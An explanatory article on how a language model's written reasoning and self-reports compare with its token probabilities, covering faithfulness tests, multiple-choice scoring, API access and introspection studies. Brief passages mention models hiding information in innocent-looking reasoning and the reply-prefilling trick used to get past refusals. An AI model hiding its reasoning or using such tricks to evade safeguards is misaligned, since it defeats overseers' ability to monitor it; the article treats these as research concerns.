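# Comparing a language model's written reasoning with its token probabilities

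## Written reasoning, token probabilities and what each could reveal

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces all its text this way, including answers, computer code and the chain of thought, which is the step-by-step working that many current models write before they answer.

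An observer has two kinds of evidence about a model: the text it writes, including its chain of thought and any explanation it gives when asked, and the probabilities of the tokens it wrote and of those it could have written instead. These can disagree. A model can write that it is unsure while its answer has a probability of 0.99, and it can list sensible reasons for an answer that was determined by a part of the question it doesn't mention. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) say in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that this is a practical concern because people could scan explanations for racial bias, deception or attempts to gain power if the explanations reported what drives a model's answers.

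Token probabilities come from the last step of a long computation, and the written reasoning is generated from those probabilities, so neither is a record of how the model reached its answer.

### From scores to text

For each possible next token the model first computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

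P(token i) = e^(logit i) / (sum of e^(logit j) over all tokens j)

If a vocabulary held only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each logit would give 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would multiply every power by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 1 always makes the higher token about 2.7 times as probable as the lower.

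The program that runs the model then draws a token at random, and in the example it would pick the top one about 67 times in 100. Most programs can also apply a temperature, a number by which they divide every logit before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 turns the logits 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities sharpen to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero the top token wins every time, a setting known as greedy decoding. So the same model, with the same logits, will give its favourite answer 51, 67 or 87 times in 100 depending on a setting outside the model, and a claim about how often it does something is incomplete without that setting. (Researchers also use the same division to bring a model's probabilities closer to its actual rate of correct answers.)

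Software usually reports a probability as its natural logarithm, called the log-probability. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-probabilities. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a tutorial for Google's Gemini models, Dong (2025) asks a model to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." as positive, negative or neutral. The sample output gives "Neutral" a log-probability of -0.0214, "Positive" -4.8219 and "Negative" -5.6293. These correspond to probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004.

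The model assigns each token a probability given the context and the tokens before it, and the probability of a longer text is the product of these probabilities. Logarithms are convenient because they turn this product into a sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36, and its log-probability is -0.11 - 0.69 - 0.22 = -1.02.

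This sum measures how likely a text is in its context, not how strongly the model "believes" the proposition that the text expresses. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, call the probability of a token given its context the fundamental unit of a language model's computation, and these probabilities give a distribution over strings of words. A string's probability can differ from the model's degree of belief in several ways. After the words "A common mistake in geography quizzes is to say that", a good model should give a high probability to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false. The true statement that Canberra is the capital shares its probability with "Australia's capital is Canberra", "It's Canberra" and every other wording, so each one may have a low probability even when nearly all of the likely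 continuations agree on the fact.

The probability of a text also falls as it gets longer. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. People who compare texts of different lengths therefore often use the average log-probability per token. Dong does this for answers that a model writes from search results, and treats the average as a confidence score. In his small demonstration, the score was highest when the search had found the right document. This makes sense because the average measures how predictable the answer is from the supplied text. However, a clear, wrong statement in a document would presumably raise the score just as much.

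Researchers who look inside models often prefer logits to probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) measure the effects of their experiments in logits, arguing that the model's computations are linear in them until the final softmax. With two possible answers, an internal change that widens the logit gap by 1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996. A change that barely affects a very confident model's probabilities may therefore be as large inside the model as one that shifts an undecided model's by 23 percentage points.

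### One answer, many chains of thought

A chain of thought complicates the reading of an answer's probability, because by the time the model reaches the answer it has a long text of its own in front of it. The number attached to the answer token is the probability of that answer given the question and that particular chain. To get the probability of the answer given the question alone, one has to add up over every chain the model might have written:

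P(answer | question) = sum over chains of P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of the model's chains of reasoning lead to A while 40% lead to B. At the end of each chain, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it has reached and 0.01 to the other. The overall probability of A is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.598, and that of B is 0.402. The 0.99 in any single transcript is therefore much higher than the model's overall probability of that answer, whether the answer is A or B.

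The 0.99 is a correct probability for the next token, given a text that has usually settled the answer by then. If the chain ends with "so the total is 42, and the answer is", the model has to do little more than copy the 42. The uncertainty came earlier, at the token where chains that end in A diverged from chains that end in B. Greedy decoding hides this uncertainty completely because the model writes the same chain each time, so all ten of ten runs return the same answer at 0.99.

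Nobody can compute the full sum, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 to the power of 5,000 possible chains of 1,000 tokens. Researchers usually estimate it by running the model many times and counting the answers. If the true share of A is 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.15 after 10 runs, 0.05 after 100 and 0.015 after 1,000, so a result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true share of anything from about 0.3 to 0.9. Rare behaviour is easy to miss, since a model that takes some harmful action once in 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of showing it in the first 100. To find where the chains diverge, researchers can regenerate the text many times from a chosen point (resampling), or cut a chain short and make the model answer at once (forced answering).

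### Behaviour, influence and internal computation

People may examine a model's written reasoning or its token probabilities to learn what the model will do, which parts of its input influence it, or which internal computation produces its output. Evidence that answers one of these questions can leave the others unanswered, and treating them as one question causes much confusion.

The output distribution is the right evidence for predicting a model's behaviour, provided that it covers the variation between chains. The probability of 0.979 on "Neutral" is a good forecast of the label Gemini would give the restaurant sentence, but it doesn't show which words led to that label or how they did so. Users can now see how the options ranked, but they can see no more than before of how the model reached that ranking. Dong's claim, in introducing the feature, that the model's reasoning is "no longer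 a black box" therefore goes too far.

To find out what influences a model's output, a tester has to change the input and compare the results. Suppose a model recommends whether to grant a loan. The tester changes only the applicant's name, and the probability of "approve" drops from 0.80 to 0.60, which shows that the name influenced the output. "Approve" is still the most likely recommendation, so someone who looked only at that would miss the effect, and ten runs of each version could easily be too few to detect it. The tester doesn't need an explanation from the model to reach this conclusion, but can use it to check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the name.

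Even a complete map of influences would not reveal the internal computation, because different computations can produce the same answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) construct such cases in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. In one example, the model has to count how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, and the answer is 2. They then alter the model so that it treats a countertop as a fruit and a grape as furniture, and the answer is still 2. An observer could not tell the altered model from the original by the answer alone, and the answer's probability might not reveal the difference either.

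#### Two meanings of "faithful"

An explanation is called faithful if it matches how the model reached its answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that influenced the output. Causal faithfulness also requires that the answer depend on the written reasoning. An explanation written after the answer can have only explanatory faithfulness, because the answer cannot have depended on it.

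The sum over chains shows where the two differ, because the question affects both the probability of each chain and the probability of the answer given the chain. A change to the question can therefore affect the answer through the chain or directly. In the extreme case, where the answer has the same probability whichever chain comes before it, the written reasoning has no effect on the answer, though it might still happen to name the right factors.

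Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring accuracy and dependence separately. First, some tasks do not need a chain of thought. They cite earlier work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, who found that writing one out brought fairly small gains in answer accuracy outside mathematical tasks, and stronger models may manage more and more tasks without one. A test that requires dependence would therefore fail some true explanations. Second, dependence guarantees little about what the words mean. A model could come to use words differently from the way people do, through gradual drift or because training rewarded it for hiding information in innocent-looking text. Its answers would then depend on every word of the chain, but a human reader would misunderstand the reasoning.

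Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank argue that all tests that work by changing the input check only whether a model is consistent with itself, since they take no account of its inner workings. Siegel and colleagues reply that if changing an input shifts the output distribution, the tester has learned a real property of the model's reasoning process, namely that it depends on that input in this context. The reply seems right, but such tests show only that the input influences the output, not the steps between them, and a dependence found in one context may be absent in another.

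The existing tests may not measure what they are meant to. Zaman and Srivastava used their altered models to check seven of them, including tests that cut the chain of thought short, insert mistakes into it, paraphrase it or replace it with dots. In a typical item, two versions of a model both answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, one because it has Berlin as the capital and the other because it has London. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first version, so a sound test should score it higher for that version. Zaman and Srivastava counted how often each test ordered such pairs correctly, where guessing would get about half right. On two models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, all seven tests often did no better than chance. Tests that gave a graded score, based on changes in the model's prediction scores, did better than those that gave a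 plain yes or no.

The result is a serious warning, with two qualifications. First, the alteration in the main experiments was new facts added to the prompt, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves to bring out the difference, so the test is valid only if the model did answer from the new facts. Second, measures that tamper with the chain of thought check whether the answer depends on it, but the paired explanations differ in whether they are true of the model. Such a measure could fail this test and still measure dependence well enough. Even with these qualifications, a faithfulness score means little until someone has checked the measure on cases where the right verdict is already known.

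#### Tools for looking inside

Studying a model's internal computation requires access to its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes a text. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from the activations, such as whether the answer the model has just given is correct. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present in the activations. That doesn't establish that the model uses it, and the probe may be detecting something else that tends to accompany it. Siegel and colleagues mention Contrast Consistent Search, a method meant to detect from activations when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue. Later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

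In activation steering, researchers find a direction in the space of activations that separates two conditions, add it while the model is running, and check whether the behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues used this method to study the confidence that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, states in words about its own answers. Adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction at the line break just after the answer raised or lowered the stated confidence, but adding it one token later had no such effect. The comparison matters because a strong enough push almost anywhere might disturb a model. Steering gives causal evidence, which a probe can't, but it shows what an artificial change can do, and the model may produce the same behaviour in other ways without it.

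### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Most of these methods need more access than a chat window provides. A chat window is enough for counting answers over repeated runs, but reading answer probabilities requires log-probabilities, testing causal faithfulness requires a chain of thought that one can see and edit, and probes and steering require the model itself. The companies that sell access to the strongest models offer less and less of this access through their APIs.

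OpenAI was already restricting access to token probabilities in 2023, when it removed the option of obtaining log-probabilities for arbitrary tokens from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two days later, a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper arguing for such measurements. They had already left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments because OpenAI's interface gave no token probabilities for chat models at the time. An interface may return log-probabilities for the tokens the model chose and a few runners-up, which is enough to see how close a decision was. But researchers can't rely on these to score a sentence of their own choosing, because its next word may rank too low to be returned.

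OpenAI now ties log-probabilities to a setting called reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. *Using GPT-6* says developers must remove the log-probability request and the temperature setting whenever the effort is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so log-probabilities are unavailable for them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but an outsider must choose for each run between having the model reason before answering and being able to read its probabilities. A user can still ask for step-by-step working in the visible answer with the effort at "none", but the results may not apply to the model when it reasons before answering. Older models without built-in reasoning were less restricted. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum,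 a user posted a working request for 20 alternatives per token from GPT-4.1 nano.

OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens either, but it gives developers a summary if they ask for one, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide written around GPT-5.5. Customers can see how many tokens the reasoning used because they pay for them. In the guide's sample response, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens are reasoning.

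Anthropic's position is similar, and in places stricter. Its Claude models return "thinking" blocks that contain only a summary of their reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, the summary is off unless the developer turns it on. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which developers must send back unchanged so that the model can continue from it in the next turn. On several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, requests that try to get the internal reasoning into the ordinary answer may be refused.

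Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The interface ignores any request for log-probabilities and always leaves that field empty in the response. On Claude 4.7 and later models, it also returns an error for any temperature below 1. This restriction suits anyone who estimates answer probabilities by counting answers across repeated runs, since the runs come from the model's distribution without sharpening. Each request returns one response, so a thousand runs take a thousand requests.

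Google has reduced developers' access to log-probabilities in its newer models. In July 2025, when Dong wrote his tutorial, developers could get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each chosen token and up to 20 alternatives. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, that the feature still worked on 2.5 Flash but not on the two newer models. According to a reply on the forum, this was intended, and Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities. The exchange doesn't mention Gemini 4. For written reasoning, Google offers optional "thought summaries" for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Developers receive only the final output by default, according to Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking").

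Reading a summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the experiments described above. If a summary omits a factor that was shown to change the answer, an outsider can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. People outside the company also can't insert a mistake into an encrypted chain of thought to see whether the answer changes.

The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Whoever runs it has the logits, the activations and the full text. OpenAI itself publishes such models under the name gpt-oss. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) presents their raw chain of thought as material for analysis and safety research, but advises developers not to show it to end users and notes that OpenAI's hosted models would not offer it. The drawback of relying on open-weight models is that the evidence comes mostly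 from smaller or older systems. Siegel and colleagues used Llama 2, Zaman and Srivastava used models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Kumaran and colleagues, though they work at Google DeepMind, used three open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. For now, mainly the companies that built GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can check how far these findings hold for those models.

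## Multiple-choice answers read from the first token and from the text

Multiple-choice questions seem like the easiest place to compare a model's words with its probabilities, because the possible answers are few and known in advance. In many tests of language models, the tester gives the model a question with options A to D, looks up the probability of each letter as the first token of the reply, and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. This shortcut needs only one pass through the model and no interpretation of free text.

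First-token scoring made sense for older models. Wang, Hu and colleagues explain in *Look at the Text* (2024) that models such as the original GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that their written replies were often impossible to interpret. Developers now train most models further to follow instructions and hold conversations (instruction tuning), so these models can answer in words. But some researchers still use first-token scoring. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which simulates survey answers with language models, requests the 20 most likely first tokens, keeps those that are option letters and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

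### Letters competing for a remainder

Suppose a model's reply opens with "Sure" with probability 0.90 and with "I", as in "I cannot answer that", with probability 0.08. Other words take 0.01, and the remaining 0.01 is split among the answer letters, with 0.006 for C, 0.002 for A and 0.001 each for B and D. First-token scoring records C, with a confidence of 60% after rescaling. But the probability that a user sees a given answer depends on all the possible openings, just as it depends on all the chains of thought the model might write. If the model chooses A in 80% of the replies that begin with "Sure", it will write A at least 72% of the time.

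The letters' ranking describes the 1% of replies that begin with a letter. Rescaling hides this, and it can also change how well a model's confidence appears to match its accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed a standard measure of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, with raw and with rescaled letter probabilities. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when both used the same rule to identify the model's answer.

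A response can also begin with an option letter that isn't its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is only an article.

They also measured how often the most likely first token was an option letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, it was a letter on 9.5% of questions in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and on 2.4% in SciQ, a set of science questions. First-token scoring still gave the model 97.1% on SciQ, so the probabilities left for the letters must have ranked them well. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored only 31.8% on the same questions, and 98.3% once the researchers had dealt with the opening words. So when the most likely first token isn't a letter, a tester can't assume either that the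 letters' probabilities are informative or that they are noise.

### Two studies from 2024

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared first-token scoring with the written answers of six instruction-tuned models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B, and Mixtral 8x7B. They used MMLU and 414 Pew Research Center survey questions about public issues, and asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. They tested four versions of the instructions. Three ranged from a plain request to select one option to a demand that the reply start with a single letter, and the fourth showed an example of the format. To identify the answers in the survey replies, they trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples, and it agreed with the human labels 99% of the time.

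On the survey questions, the two methods gave different answers 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of this, since the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions, but many mismatches were unrelated to refusal. The MMLU results are below. The Gemma figures come from the follow-up study, *Look at the Text*.

| Model | Different answers | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
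|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

If the letter probabilities were unrelated to the written answers, the two would differ on about 75% of four-option questions. The bottom two models are closer to that rate than to full agreement. Gemma 7B's first-token score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, though its written answers are right half the time. Similar accuracy can also hide disagreement. Mistral 7B v0.2's two scores are 0.4 points apart, but its first-token and written answers differ on one question in ten. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" category, but first-token scoring would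 still record an answer to each.

Stricter instructions helped most of the models, but the example of the format introduced a bias. It ended with "Answer: C", and Llama 2 70B's most likely letter was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the researchers only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. When the researchers changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", both the most likely letters and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

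In the follow-up, Wang and colleagues tested four models on MMLU questions with typos, swapped words, reordered options or extra options. They used entropy to measure how much the answers varied. Entropy here is 0 if the answer never changes and 2 if four different answers come up equally often. With reordered options, Llama 2 7B scored 1.04 for first-token answers and 0.68 for written answers, Gemma 7B scored 0.87 and 0.56, and Mistral 7B scored 0.52 for both. Adding "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know" to the options changed the first-token answer on up to nearly 70% of questions for the Llama 2 and Gemma models, far more often than it changed the written answer.

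Written answers may seem steadier partly because a model that always refuses counts as perfectly consistent. Refusals can't explain the whole difference, though, because Gemma 7B rarely answered outside the given options and its written answers were still much steadier than its first-token answers.

The researchers also tried reading a later token: the second for Llama 2, whose replies began with a space, and the third for Gemma, whose replies usually repeated the word "Answer:". This made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers.

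Reading the answer from the text can also cause errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that their scoring program looked for the correct letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. When they asked five small models to reason step by step on a set of science questions, measured accuracy fell from 71–90% to 10–20%, because the replies opened with words like "Let" or "First" and gave the letter in mid-sentence. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 94% of the lost accuracy.

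### Writing the start of the answer for the model

One fix is to supply the opening words of the reply. Cappelletti and colleagues began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities of the next token. The model continues from these words as if it had generated them. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which a user starts the model's reply with something like "Sure! Here's the answer:" to avoid a refusal.

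The share of MMLU questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's most likely token was an option letter rose from 9.5% to 99.3%. The eight models' average accuracy gains across 14 benchmarks ranged from 1.8 to 25.9 points, though a few individual scores fell. Asking the model in the prompt to answer only with an option was much less reliable.

The prefix worked less well for some models. Even with it, the most likely token was a letter on only 41.2% of MMLU questions for Microsoft's Phi-4 and 61.9% for Mistral Nemo. Results also depend on how the tester handles the space after "Answer:". The model can produce the space and letter together as one token, or the tester can supply the space and read the bare letter, which is a different token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that this choice changed accuracy by up to 11 points and changed which of 15 models came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first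 when the tester read the bare letter, and Qwen 2.5 72B did when the token included the space.

A prefix doesn't make the answers stable either. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open models predict how people described to them would answer political surveys. Adding "My answer is" improved the predictions a little on some surveys and made them slightly worse on another. The researchers also tested whether a model gave the same answer when the options were reversed or lost their letters, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The largest models scored 0.32 with the prefix, and 0.76 when they wrote freely and then classified their own replies.

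A deeper limitation is that the prefix forces the model to commit to an answer at once, which may not be the answer it would otherwise give. The model can no longer open with a refusal or work through the problem first. That may be fine in a test of knowledge, but it is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a user who asks about a moral dilemma. Cappelletti and colleagues show that accuracy with the prefix was often close to that of free-form answers, but as Mistral 7B's scores illustrate, similar accuracy doesn't mean that the answers were the same.

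### One answer in several wordings

Some testers compare the probabilities of the options' full text instead of their letters. As in the Canberra example, the probability of one answer is then split among its different wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) called this problem "surface form competition" in their paper *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't on the list. "Puddle" could then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath" even if the model gives baths of all kinds far more probability than puddles. In another example, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written "U.S. of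 A."

To correct for this, they divided an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". The resulting score measures how much more likely the question makes the option, even if the option is a rare phrase. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, this raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

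Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from other wordings can change the result. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would bring "puddle" to 0.45, still below 0.55. In general, other wordings can't change the result if the leftover probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options.

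Listing the options in the prompt usually reduces the probability that falls outside them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition from text outside the options could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. But for some older models, including OPT 30B, listing the options raised their total probability and lowered accuracy. A high total shows that the model is following the answer format, but it may still choose the wrong option.

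Different wordings of one answer compete for the first token even when each option has only one letter as its label. "C", "Sure! It's C" and "The answer is C" all give the same answer but start with different tokens. In the example with "Sure" above, the leftover is 0.99 and the gap between C and A is 0.004, so the test gives no assurance. The opposite problem arises when a tester reads only the first token of a longer answer, because different answers can share that token. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes that "red car" and "red bus" share a first token, whose probability is only an upper limit on the probability of either answer.

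### Opening words after training

The models in the 2024 studies are old, but newer ones can have even stronger habits about how to begin. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) studied the first word of models' solutions to maths problems, typically "First", "Let" or "To". For each problem, they ranked the possible first tokens by probability, forced the model to start with a particular one, and let it finish normally.

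On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable opening an average probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most probable about 3 in 10 million. It solved 96.66% of the problems when it continued from the most probable opening and 96.63% when it continued from the twentieth. The pattern was less clear in other models. Qwen3.6 27B had the largest drop, from 96.4% to 90.1%, although its most probable opening was about 260,000 times as likely as its twentieth.

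The version of Gemma 4 31B without instruction tuning spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% after its first-choice opening to 55.3% after its twentieth. Its preferences among openings therefore carried some information about which ones would lead to a correct answer, and the tuned version's preferences carried much less. The comparison can't show which stage of training caused the difference, and only the tuned model's prompts included chat formatting.

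Kim and No identify one process that can strengthen the preference. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, even an opening "To" that didn't help solve the problem. A common opening appears in many successful attempts, and its probability kept rising in Kim and No's training runs.

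These were maths problems with free-form solutions, so the result doesn't directly measure errors in multiple-choice scoring. Different first words led to solutions that differed in content, but the tuned Gemma's near-certainty about its first word barely predicted whether it would get the problem right. If a model started multiple-choice replies with "The" with the same probability of 0.995, the four letters would share at most 0.005, however sure the model was of its answer. The tiny probability of "C" would then result from the model's habit of phrasing and wouldn't indicate doubt about C.

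## Judgments about language, asked for and measured

In a multiple-choice test, the tester asks the model a question and chooses how to read the reply. The tester can also test judgments about language without asking a question. For example, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" are what linguists call a minimal pair, because they differ in one word that makes the second ungrammatical. The tester can compare the probabilities the model gives the two sentences, or show it both and ask which is better English.

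Suppose the log-probabilities are -21 for the sentence with "has" and -25 for the one with "have". The difference of 4 means the model is about 55 times as likely to write the first. This measurement works even on a model whose training data never included the word "grammatical". To answer a question about whether a sentence is grammatical, the model also has to interpret that word and follow the instructions.

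The comparison is also a good test of whether models can report on themselves. Testers can rarely check a model's statements about itself against a known answer. But if they ask a model which of two sentences it is more likely to write, they can check its answer against the probabilities it assigns to each.

### From predicting words to judging sentences

In 2023, Hu and Levy compared the judgments about language that models give when asked with those measured from their token probabilities. Some linguists were already drawing conclusions about language models from their answers alone. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues, for example, had asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with rare constructions and concluded that it did not understand even common words.

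Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. In the first of four experiments, the models predicted the last word of a sentence such as "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large wings". The researchers compared the probability of "wings" after the rest of the sentence alone with its probability after a question about which word was most likely to come next. In the second, the models chose between two words to end a sentence, such as "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". In the third, they judged one sentence at a time, and in the fourth, they chose between the two sentences of a minimal pair.

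Measuring probabilities nearly always gave better results than asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the task moved from predicting the next word to judging whole sentences, and as the question put more text between the sentence and the answer. Models that did better than chance were more accurate when given both sentences of a pair than when judging each alone. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about language doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

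A small test in Chinese had the opposite result. When asked, GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs, but it assigned the right sentence a higher probability in about 60%. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may estimate the probability of a Chinese sentence poorly when no other Chinese text comes before it.

### Two scores for the same pair

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard test of English grammar, and 378 pairs of sentences that differed by only one word, taken from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*.

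They gave each pair two scores. The direct preference is the difference between the sentences' log-probabilities:

direct = log P(sentence 1) - log P(sentence 2)

For the asked preference, they showed the model both sentences and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They did this in both orders, because a model may favour one of the numbers whatever the sentences say:

asked = ½ × [log P("1" | original order) - log P("2" | original order) + log P("2" | reversed order) - log P("1" | reversed order)]

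Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.8 when the grammatical sentence comes first, but gives "2" a probability of 0.4 when that sentence comes second. The two differences are 1.39 and -0.41, and their average is 0.49. The model is biased towards "1", but the positive average means it still favours the grammatical sentence. Both scores therefore come from token probabilities, and they differ in what the tester gives the model to read. The study used eight prompts, some of which asked about one sentence at a time, and ended each with "My answer is" so that the next token would be a number.

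All the models did better than chance by both methods, but the methods often disagreed about which sentence was better. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa corrects for the fact that two accurate methods will often agree even if their errors are unrelated. For example, if each is right on 85% of pairs, they will agree on 74.5% of them. The kappa was only about 0.25, which in this example would mean agreement on 81% of pairs.

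### Near-identical models as rivals

Weak agreement does not rule out introspection, since a noisy report can still contain information that only the model has. To test for this, Song and colleagues asked whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's. They usually will to some extent, simply because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. If two models learned from the same text, each one's answers will help predict the other's probabilities, though neither has access to the other's.

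The fairest comparison is therefore with a near-identical model. The OLMo 2 family includes seed variants, which learned from the same data in a different order. Song and colleagues ranked these as the most similar models, followed by versions of one model with and without instruction tuning, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. They also measured similarity by the correlation between two models' direct preferences. For the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, they then calculated how strongly each model's asked preferences correlated with every model's direct preferences, including its own.

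Similar models predicted one another better, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. Among the OLMo models, using a model's own probabilities instead of the others' changed the correlation by between -0.011 and 0.008, depending on the set of sentences, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

The comparison with seed variants may be too demanding to settle the question. Suppose a model's answers reflected its own probabilities very noisily, with a correlation of 0.15, and those probabilities had a correlation of 0.95 with a seed variant's. The answers would then have a correlation of about 0.14 with the variant's probabilities. The difference between 0.15 and this correlation would be less than 0.01, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

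Comparisons between unrelated models provide stronger evidence. The regression results imply that, on the disputed pairs, these models' direct preferences had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with one another. If a model's answers were a reading of its own probabilities, their correlation with an unrelated model's probabilities should be only about 0.03. It was about 0.10, not far below the 0.13 for the model's own probabilities. The answers seem to draw mostly on knowledge of English that the models share.

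However, only three of the eight prompts asked what the model itself would produce, and the main analysis averaged over all eight. The other five asked about English, with questions such as "Which sentence is grammatically correct?" That question has the same right answer for every model, and a model that answers it from what it has learned about grammar isn't misreporting anything.

### Asking which word comes next

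The second experiment dealt more directly with the models' own probabilities. Song and colleagues gave the models the start of a text and two possible next words. Some prompts asked which word the model was more likely to produce, and the measured probabilities are by definition the right answer to that question.

They built four sets of 1,000 items. One set came from Wikipedia and another from news articles that most of the models couldn't have seen in training. One item began "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their" and offered "base" or "untrained" as the next word. The models nearly always chose the original word by both methods, which left little room for differences between models. The researchers therefore made two sets without correct answers, one by replacing every word of the news sentences with another of the same part of speech, and the other by stringing together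 random words. On these sets, a model couldn't match its own probabilities just by giving the sensible answer.

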